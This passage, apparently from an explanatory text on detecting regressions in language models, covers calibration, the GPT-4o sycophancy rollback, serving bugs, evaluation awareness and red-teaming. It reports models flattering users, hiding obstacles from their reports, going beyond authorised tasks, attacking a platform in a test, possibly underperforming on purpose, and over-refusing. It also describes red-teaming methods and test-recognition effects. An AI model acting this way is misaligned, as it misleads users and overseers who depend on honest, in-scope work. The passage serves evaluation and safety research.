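PPO raised the average by 0.2 points but lowered the mathematics score by 5.3. On the full set of 1,319 problems, a drop that large would be statistically significant even if the SFT and PPO models had solved none of the same problems. A team choosing a model by its average would pick the one trained with DPO and FlipGuard, which has the highest average in the table but lost 15 points in mathematics.

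Even separate accuracy scores for each test can miss a loss of calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF on multiple-choice exam questions. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. On part of MMLU, however, the expected calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.074.

To calculate this error, researchers group answers by the probability the model assigned them. In each group they take the gap between the average probability and the share of answers that were correct, then average the gaps, weighted by group size. GPT-4's probabilities were off by 0.7 percentage points on average before RLHF and by 7.4 points afterwards.

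Accuracy depends only on which option the model ranks highest, so the probabilities can become badly wrong without affecting it. Suppose a customer's application accepts 1,000 answers that the model considers 95% likely to be correct. If the model is well calibrated, about 50 of them are wrong. If it is overconfident by 7.4 points, about 124 are wrong. A regression suite can detect this overconfidence with little extra work if it saves the probability of each answer option as well as the chosen answer.

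### Faulty test items

Some apparent regressions come from errors in the test. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

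The auditors had selected problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. A test that accepts only one of several correct solutions can count a harmless change of style as a negative flip.

The audit also found that the training data of leading models included some of the problems. This can hide a regression, because a model may still reproduce a memorized solution after it has become worse at solving new problems. Recently written problems are a better check.

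Reading the flips is an efficient way to find faulty items. In the example with 1,000 questions, someone could read the 60 negative flips in an afternoon and sort them into lost abilities, format changes, cut-off answers and errors in the test.

The reviewer should also read the 65 positive flips. If about a tenth of the flips in each group come from faulty items, removing only the six faulty negative flips would reduce the negative flips from 60 to 54 and raise the apparent net gain from 5 items to 11. After correcting or removing an item, the team should rescore the saved answers of both versions.

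## Regressions that passed the tests before release

Developers sometimes release an update that has passed its tests and then learn from users that the model has become worse. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of three such episodes. Training caused one of them, the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and the software around the model caused the other two.

### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT in early 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

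OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each one, the company tested many small training changes separately, combined them in a single model and evaluated the result. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone. They were intended to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory, which is what ChatGPT keeps from earlier conversations.

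One of OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Reinforcement learning on the model already used several rewards with different weights. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had limited sycophancy. People sometimes favour answers that agree with them, so the new reward probably made the model more flattering. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed one change at a time, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

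The formula for the optimal policy shows how three harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a frank answer and a flattering one, and the frank answer scores 0.6 higher. Each change then shifts the gap by 0.25 in favour of flattery. At a β of 0.05, the optimal policy behaves as follows:

| Changes applied | Lead of the frank answer | Optimal policy |
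|---|---|---|
| One | 0.35 | Frank answer about 1,100 times as likely |
| Two | 0.10 | Frank answer about 7 times as likely |
| All three | −0.15 | Flattering answer about 20 times as likely |

A team that tested each change separately would see almost no flattery.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined model covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The people who tried the update seemed to like it. No deployment test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

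Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Willison (2025) considers overruling the testers the biggest mistake.

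The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it relied partly on the same ratings as the new reward. If training teaches a model to get more thumbs-ups, a test that counts thumbs-ups will show an improvement whether the answers have become more useful or more flattering. Recruiting more users would measure their first reaction more precisely but wouldn't fix that problem. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

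The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong, and late that night its staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April they began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised several changes to its process:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement and the A/B test looked good.
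- It would add sycophancy tests to the deployment process and improve its other offline and A/B tests.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

The model behaved worse without losing benchmark ability, and OpenAI reported no drop in mathematics or coding. Changing the system prompt mitigated much of the harm without altering the weights, so the model could evidently still give more balanced answers. The case looks like the over-optimisation seen with reward models, here of user approval, and training on pretraining text to preserve old skills would have done little to prevent it.

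### Faults in the serving software

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had gotten worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

On 5 August, a routing bug began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem worse, and at the peak two days later 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so a few users had a much worse experience.

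A separate misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some people who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. In the same week, a change to the sampling code exposed a compiler bug that could discard the most probable next token. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this bug, and Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were on.

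Anthropic says its evaluations missed the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A fault that affects few requests also has little effect on an average score. If a bug affects 0.8% of requests and cuts accuracy on them from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 points. If it affects 16% of requests, accuracy falls by 6.4 points, but a test will show this drop only if its questions go through the affected servers. Anthropic therefore promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and to use tests that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones.

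### Faults in the product around the model

Complaints about Claude returned in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. Developers who called the model directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Why testing did not prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to reduce delays | 4 March to 7 April | Tests showed slightly worse results and much shorter delays, and Anthropic accepted the trade |
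| Deletion of old reasoning when a user returned to an idle session | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, but only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Several weeks of tests showed no regression |

The instruction to write less limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final responses, unless the task needed more. After the complaints, Anthropic's staff removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction immediately. Anthropic doesn't give the number of test items, so outsiders can't judge whether chance could explain the drop. But withdrawing one instruction had so little downside that waiting for stronger evidence would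 have made no sense.

The bug in idle sessions got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and employees' use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week. Many employees had been using a different build from the public one, so Anthropic now plans to have more of them use the exact public version. It also plans to run a broad suite of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to introduce riskier changes gradually.

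Anthropic's decision to lower the reasoning effort was a different kind of mistake, because the tests had detected the loss but could not measure whether users would accept it in return for speed. Fortune (2026) reports that some users cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

All three episodes looked to users as if the model had got worse, so a team needs to find out which layer of the system changed before it tries to fix anything.

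| Comparison | Likely location of the fault if the results differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new weights, with the same servers and prompts | Training | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
| The same weights on a trusted test server and on production servers | Serving | Claude, August and September 2025 |
| The same weights and servers, through the API and through the product | Prompts, settings or conversation history | Claude Code, March and April 2026 |

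To compare the two servers, a team can give both the same text and check the probabilities they assign to each next token, which should match apart from small rounding differences. This is more sensitive than grading finished answers. The check also has to cover the sampling code, since a server can calculate the right probabilities and then discard the most probable token. Retraining Claude with a larger KL penalty or more pretraining text would not have fixed any of these bugs, and it could have caused new regressions.

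### Changed behaviour or lost ability

Even when the weights have changed, a lower score doesn't prove that the model has lost an ability. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) started a long dispute about this by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first edition, GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The share of its programming answers that could be run exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%.

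The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the results showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. All 500 numbers in the test were prime. When they tried composite numbers, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version "composite". Always answering "prime" scores 100% on a test made up of primes, and always answering "composite" scores zero. On an even mix, both would score 50%, because neither involves telling primes from composites.

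On the programming problems, the June version often put formatting marks around its code. The marks stopped the answer from running as written but did not affect whether the code inside them was correct.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to the test and still found a drop, from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of it to GPT-4 becoming less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. The 84% is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that the March version almost always answered "prime", since that would have scored about 50% on the expanded test. The March version may have been better at this task as people normally prompted it. It is unclear whether the June version could do as well when it did reason step by step.

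For customers, changed behaviour can be as disruptive as lost ability. A program that ran GPT-4's code automatically in March could have stopped working in June. But its owner could fix that by removing the formatting marks, whereas a lost ability may require more training. A team can distinguish the two by making increasingly strong attempts to bring the old performance back:

1. Try several new prompts, including ones that state the answer format and ask for reasoning.
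2. Put a few solved examples in the prompt.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model briefly on a small number of examples, then test it on different items.

The old version should go through the same steps, because a better prompt may raise its score too. The table shows two invented outcomes for a new version whose score has fallen from 80% to 55%.

| Test | Old version | New version, behaviour changed | New version, ability lost |
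|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 80 | 55 | 55 |
| Best new prompt | 82 | 73 | 57 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | 83 | 80 | 60 |
| Brief fine-tuning | 84 | 83 | 65 |

Evaluators should choose the best prompt on one set of items and score it on another, because the highest of several noisy scores usually overstates the prompt's true performance. Fine-tuning needs a further control because it can teach a skill as well as uncover one. If a similar model that never had the skill improves just as much from the same examples, the recovery is weak evidence that the new version had kept the skill. A failure to recover the skill is weaker evidence than a success, because a better prompt might still recover it.

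By this test, the loss that PPO-ptx left on SQuADv2 looks like changed behaviour, since it disappeared when the prompt included solved examples.

### Tests that the model recognises

Passing a test is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside it. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, worked with OpenAI to measure how often a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in an evaluation. That rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental reinforcement learning run. They also found evidence that models behave better when they think they are being tested.

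The effect on a test score is simple to calculate. If q is the share of test cases that the model recognises, then

measured failure rate = q · (failure rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − q) · (failure rate when it does not).

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves in 10% of other cases. If it recognises 2% of the test cases, the measured failure rate is 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, the measured rate is 7.9%, so the model appears to have improved by about two points although its behaviour in ordinary use hasn't changed. If it recognises 95%, the measured rate is 0.5%.

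A suite with no failures has the same weakness. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate under those conditions is below about 0.3%. If it recognised 950 of them as tests, only the other 50 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the upper limit on its failure rate there rises to about 6%. The number recognised is also uncertain, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

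A model's awareness that it is being tested usually distorts capability benchmarks less than tests of honesty, obedience and restraint. A model that recognises a mathematics test normally has no reason to answer differently, unless it is deliberately underperforming. In tests of behaviour, it may have learned which answer evaluators want. A team can reduce the problem by building test cases from realistic work and by reporting scores separately for runs in which the model's reasoning mentions a test. If evaluation awareness rises between two versions, an unchanged score is weaker evidence that behaviour has stayed the same.

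### A release that the tests stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal alignment tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task a user had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and how it reported its work.

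The model was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. This improvement may be related to the overstepping, since a model that has learned to keep going may also do so when it should stop and ask. Averaging the results of both kinds of test could have hidden the problem, but OpenAI treated staying within scope as a requirement that other gains could not offset. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the company plans to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning.

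OpenAI had been watching closely for this behaviour since July 2026, when its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. It used that incident to build an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.1, never did. But Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in the institute's simulations. Both results can be correct because the two tests used different tasks, and a score of 0% on a test modelled on one incident doesn't rule out related failures.

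OpenAI released the next model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, advertises better results on demanding tasks with less output. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes less favourable findings from OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI also saw regressions in jailbreak resistance and adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests.

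GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which makes its similar alignment scores harder to interpret. thezvi suspects that it detected it was being evaluated on some biology tests and underperformed, whether or not by conscious choice, but offers this only as the explanation that best fits mixed results. Leaving out obstacles is close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may have had the fault to a much smaller degree, but without comparable figures for the two models, outsiders can't tell whether the model improved enough or OpenAI applied a different standard.

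The measurements used for release decisions can also be wrong. In the change log for GPT-6 Astra's system card, OpenAI (2026) corrected the scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations. A team that discovers such an error after launch should check whether the corrected score would have changed its decision.

### Deciding when the signals conflict

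OpenAI weighed its testers' doubts about GPT-4o against good benchmark and A/B test results. A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows why those results deserved little weight.

Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, such as flattering users. Testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones, so their unease raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 25%. Good scores in mathematics and coding leave it at 25% if faulty updates do as well as sound ones on those tests. If 80% of faulty updates and 60% of sound ones do well in A/B tests, a good A/B result raises the chance to 31%.

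A direct test of sycophancy would be much more informative. If it caught 80% of faulty updates and wrongly flagged 5% of sound ones, a pass would lower the chance that an update is faulty from 31% to 9%, and a failure would raise it to 88%. OpenAI's deployment process had no such test.

This suggests a rule for release decisions: a good result counts against a suspected fault only if the fault would probably have made that result worse. If no existing result meets this condition, the team should delay the release until it has run a test that does. In practice, this means:

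1. Ask the testers to turn their unease into a claim that others can check, such as "it agrees with users who are wrong".
2. Set aside benchmarks that don't exercise the behaviour, and A/B measures that reward it.
3. Write new cases, run the old and new versions on them, and have people judge the responses without knowing which version wrote them.
4. Hold the release if the fault appears and exceeds the limit set for that behaviour, even if the average score has risen.
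5. If the new test finds nothing, release the update gradually and look for the same fault in real use.

Testers should be able to delay a release in this way but not block it indefinitely, because people also feel uneasy about harmless changes in style. If testers can't describe the fault well enough for anyone to test for it, a reasonable next step is a small trial over several weeks, which gives volunteers time to notice problems they would miss when giving a quick thumbs-up.

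User feedback should carry more weight on questions about what users want. Anthropic's tests correctly showed that lower reasoning effort made Claude Code faster and slightly less capable, but only users could say whether they wanted that trade-off. User feedback is a poor way to judge flattery, because users may enjoy it before they notice the harm.

If the evidence remains mixed, the decision should depend on how easily the team could undo a mistake. Anthropic could withdraw an instruction based on one 3% drop because withdrawing it was easy. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day, although some users had already received bad advice by then. A model that acts on a user's files and accounts needs a stricter standard, because restoring the previous version doesn't reverse actions the new one has already taken.

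## Red-teaming as a search for unmeasured failures

Red-teaming is a search for inputs that make a model fail. The testers, who may be people or other models, choose each input based on the last response, so they can find failures that nobody thought to put in a regression suite. Most red teams look for harmful behaviour, such as insults or help with a crime, and few look for lost skills. Red-teaming therefore protects capability mostly indirectly, when the team turns a failure it has found into a test for every later version.

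*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) showed what red-teaming can add to fixed tests. The same group at Anthropic had earlier found with fixed tests that a prompt containing examples of helpful, honest and harmless conduct made a model less toxic. But when people attacked the prompted model in conversation, they succeeded about as often as they did without the prompt. The researchers suspect that the fixed tests were less adversarial than the people.

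### Turning a failure into a test

A team can organise the work as a loop:

1. **Scope.** Choose the version to test, the kinds of failure to look for, and what counts as a failure.
2. **Probe.** Let testers explore, and save every conversation, including the ones in which nothing went wrong.
3. **Grade.** Decide which responses are failures, and have a second person check a sample.
4. **Reproduce.** Run each failing prompt many times on both the new version and the old one.
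5. **Add to the suite.** Write fresh prompts that exercise the same weakness.
6. **Retest.** After a repair, run the whole suite, because the repair may have damaged something else.

Running the old version in step 4 shows whether the failure is a regression. If both versions fail equally often, the latest training didn't cause the problem, though it may still need fixing. A single run isn't enough, because many failures are intermittent. If a model fails on a prompt 10% of the time, 20 new responses have an 88% chance of including at least one failure.

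Step 5 calls for fresh prompts because testers keep a prompt only if the model failed on it. If the model fails on a prompt half the time, an unchanged model will pass a single retest half the time and look repaired. The original prompt also makes comparing the new version with the old one unfair, since testers found it by attacking the new version and never searched as hard for the old version's weaknesses.

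### Human testers

Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attacks on models with 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. At each turn of a conversation, the worker saw two responses and picked the more harmful one. Showing two responses makes a failure more likely to appear, since one that occurs in 10% of responses will appear in 19% of pairs. The choices also provided comparisons for training a reward model to recognise harm.

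The models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other models showed no clear trend with size. But the attacks covered the possible failures unevenly. About 50 crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Some workers reused the same template with different words, which was a quick way to earn money because the task paid per set of conversations. Nobody tried to misuse the models' ability to write code, although their training data included Python. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found a class of successful attacks missing from the crowdworkers' data.

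People also disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. Three reviewers read 1,000 of the conversations and rated each attack from 0 to 4. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

### Models as testers

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to question another, a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher. A smaller model classified the chatbot's replies as offensive or not. The chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of the half a million generated questions (3.7%).

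The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the questioner for eliciting offensive replies from the chatbot. The rate of offensive replies rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The questioner's output had become less varied, as an RLHF policy's can, and for a similar reason. With a stronger KL penalty, its questions were about as varied and as difficult as those written by paid human attackers.

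Lists of harm categories can keep a search broad, but *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) warns that the usual lists are too coarse and leave out rare cases.

Newer tools hold whole conversations and simulate the software that a model can use. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) gives each test to an "auditor" model, which follows a short written description of a scenario. The auditor plays the user, invents files and tool results, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A "judge" model then scores the transcript on 36 characteristics, such as deception of the user. In the first trial, five auditors ran 111 scenarios on each of 14 models. The models sometimes tried to report wrongdoing when the act was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the sea. This is a failure of judgement as much as of safety, and few people would have thought to write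 a test for it.

Petri's scores are useful mainly for comparing models, or two versions of a model, on the same scenarios. Many of the scenarios don't try to elicit a given behaviour, so the average score for that behaviour depends on the mix of scenarios. A team therefore can't use the scores to estimate how often users will see a failure.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 scenarios and tried to make them less recognisable as tests. More realistic scenarios and a filter for implausible auditor behaviour together cut the rate at which Claude models' output identified the situation as a test by a median of 47%. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because the realistic scenarios made the opportunity to misbehave so hard to spot that some models missed it, not because the models had become more cautious. Petri 3.0, which Anthropic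 has handed to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, can run tests with a product's real system prompt and surrounding software.

Once a search has found a failure, the team needs to know how common it is. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that takes one behaviour, generates many scenarios around it, and reports the share in which the behaviour clearly appears. To check the tool, Gupta and colleagues used hidden instructions to create ten versions of a model, each with a different odd behaviour. Bloom distinguished nine of them from the normal model, and in the tenth case the normal model had the same habit. The best judge model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.86 on 40 transcripts.

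The results also depend on which model conducts the conversations. For one of the odd habits, the gap between the altered and normal models was about one point when GPT-5 was the tester and about six points with other testers. Switching to a weaker tester can therefore make a new version look better than the old one.

### What a clean result means

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of requests. The chance that n independent requests produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is approximately

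p = 3/n.

If 3,000 test requests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. A service that handles a million requests a day could still produce 1,000 failures a day.

This limit holds only if the requests are a random sample of real use, which red-team probes are not. The same Gopher chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of one set of questions and over 40% of another. We can't infer the rate for ordinary users from either figure. Perez and colleagues therefore treat a run with no failures as evidence of low risk only for the kind of input they tested.

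A red team can find no failures and still miss a large one in a kind of request it never tried. Suppose 5% of a product's real requests are in Polish, the red team wrote none in Polish, and the new version fails on 20% of the real Polish requests. The new version then fails on at least 1% of all real requests, ten times the supposed limit of 0.1%.

Repetition weakens the result further. If 3,000 probes consist of 60 templates with 50 variants each, and all the variants of a template succeed or fail together, the team has effectively run only 60 independent tests. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 5%, even for requests just like the templates.

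A team that wants a failure rate for ordinary use should draw requests at random from real traffic, with suitable privacy protection, grade the responses, and report the result separately from the red team's. Random sampling estimates how often common failures occur, while red-teaming is better suited to finding rare failures that would do serious damage.

### Coverage and disagreement between teams

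Two red teams can examine the same model and report very different findings. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six public exercises and found no agreed scope, method or standard of success. Some organisations tested once, while others used early findings to choose what to examine next. Crowds with limited time kept returning to areas where harmful answers were easy to get, so harder areas may have gone untested. Specialists with more time chose different risks and explored them in more depth. Only three of the six exercises published examples of the failures they found.

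The evidence about crowds comes mainly from two exercises, one of them run by Ganguli and colleagues, so it doesn't establish how crowds behave in general. Still, it shows that readers learn little from the claim "we red-teamed the model" unless they also know the number of testers, their expertise, the time they had and the areas they covered.

Teams can also disagree about the same responses. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success*, took eight automated graders from published research and applied them to 1,040 responses to one kind of attack. Depending on the grader and the model attacked, the share of successful attacks ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Two of the graders even disagreed about which model was weaker:

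| Grader | Successful attacks on Llama 2 (%) | Successful attacks on Llama 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human reader | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5 | 7.7 |

The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama 3's fake news stories and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the human reader had passed, and 32 of these appeared to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons, which it had flagged because of their topic. The human labels came from one of the researchers and could also be wrong, but counting a refusal to discuss bombs as a successful attack is clearly a mistake.

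These errors also raise the upper limit on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. The HarmBench classifier flagged 27 of the 48 responses that the human reader considered harmful, and OpenAI Moderation flagged 13. If a grader found no harmful responses to 3,000 random requests, the upper limit would be about 0.18% at the HarmBench classifier's detection rate and 0.37% at OpenAI Moderation's.

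A team can save reading time by using several graders to choose which responses a person should read. In this comparison, all eight graders rejected 918 responses, all eight accepted 10, and they disagreed on the other 112. A person who read only the 122 accepted or disputed responses would have seen at least 45 of the 48 harmful ones.

### Repairs that cause over-refusal

After finding a harmful answer, a team usually trains the model to refuse similar requests. The model may then also refuse harmless requests that resemble them, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a frozen process. This over-refusal is a loss of capability for the programmer.

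Red-team scores don't measure over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer. In Ganguli and colleagues' experiment, the models that were hardest to attack generated 16 responses and kept the two that looked least harmful. These models tended to avoid harm by being evasive.

The remedy is to pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one that has similar wording but an acceptable purpose. Some pairs go into training, so that refusing everything on the topic no longer fits the data, and others go into the regression suite. Public over-refusal test sets, such as XSTest and OR-Bench, are a useful starting point, but a team's own pairs will be closer to the failure it has just repaired.

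The table shows invented results for two possible repairs.

| | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless partners refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 70 | 2 |
| Repair A | 98 | 25 |
| Repair B | 95 | 4 |

A team that checks only the harmful prompts will prefer Repair A and miss how many more harmless requests it refuses. Suppose every million real requests include 1,000 harmful ones of this kind and 20,000 harmless ones that resemble them. Repair A then blocks 280 more harmful requests than before and wrongly refuses 4,600 more harmless ones, while Repair B blocks 250 more and wrongly refuses 400 more. Blocking the extra 30 harmful requests might justify 4,200 more wrongful refusals if the subject were biological weapons, but not if it were swearing.

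### Lower reasoning scores after safety training

Safety training can also damage skills unrelated to the requests it covers. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on s1.1-32B, a reasoning model further trained from Qwen-32B-Instruct. Each run applied supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful questions, paired with one of two sets of answers. DirectRefusal answers give a short, fixed piece of reasoning and then refuse, while SafeChain answers include long reasoning before the final response. Each run lasted five epochs and took 10 to 15 minutes on eight GPUs.

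| Model | AIME24 (competition mathematics) | GPQA (advanced science) | MATH500 (mathematics) | Average | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it cut the average reasoning score by almost half and left the model worse than it was before its reasoning training. SafeChain had a much smaller effect on both harmful answers and reasoning. Its drop on AIME24 is three problems out of 30, which could easily be chance. Its drop on MATH500 is 21 problems out of 500, which is significant at the 5% level under McNemar's test, no matter how many individual answers changed in each direction.

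The size of the loss varied with the model. On GPQA, a DeepSeek model of the same size lost only 1.0 point after SafeChain, while its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B, a third reasoning model, lost 8.1 points, and its harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model lost little because a related model had written SafeChain's answers, so the training text was close to its own style. This fits earlier evidence that models forget less when they train on text resembling their own. DirectRefusal's short reasoning may have taught the model to think less, but length can't fully explain the damage, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a finding that safety data with shorter reasoning can give a better balance between safety and reasoning.

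The experiment is probably better evidence of how much a crude repair reduces capabilities than of how much safety training does in general. The researchers mixed in no mathematics or other general data, and used SFT where a developer might use reinforcement learning. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes limiting SFT to a warm-up, then training with verifiable rewards on moderately difficult examples.

Some of the apparent safety gain in the harm scores may be over-refusal. Huang and colleagues give a request for a Spanish swear word as an example of a harmful question, but many people would want a model to answer it.

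### Protecting general ability during a repair

A team can alter the training updates themselves so that a repair interferes less with other skills. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* does this with gradient projection. The method uses small sets of general examples, 100 to 200 for each skill, and computes the gradient of the model's loss on each set. These gradients show which changes to the weights would affect the skills most. Before each safety update, the code removes the part of the safety gradient that lies along those directions:

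new g = g − Σ (g · uⱼ) uⱼ.

Here g is the safety gradient, and the uⱼ are perpendicular directions of length one that span the gradients for the general skills.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the safety gradient is (3, 4) while the gradient for a general skill is (−1, 0). A small training step of size η against the safety gradient raises the loss on the general skill by 3η and lowers the safety loss by 25η. Projection changes the safety gradient to (0, 4). The step then leaves the general skill unchanged and still lowers the safety loss by 16η.

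This protection is approximate because it treats the loss as linear near the current weights. It also removes overlap whether helpful or harmful, so a safety update that would have improved a general skill no longer does.

The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct safety training with SFT and then DPO, and compared projection with weight averaging and with replay of 10,000 general examples.

| Test | Before safety training | SFT, then DPO | With replay | With weight averaging | With projection |
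|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (resisting harmful requests) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 73.2 | 73.4 | 97.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 56.9 | 60.4 | 64.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.9 | 72.9 | 70.6 |

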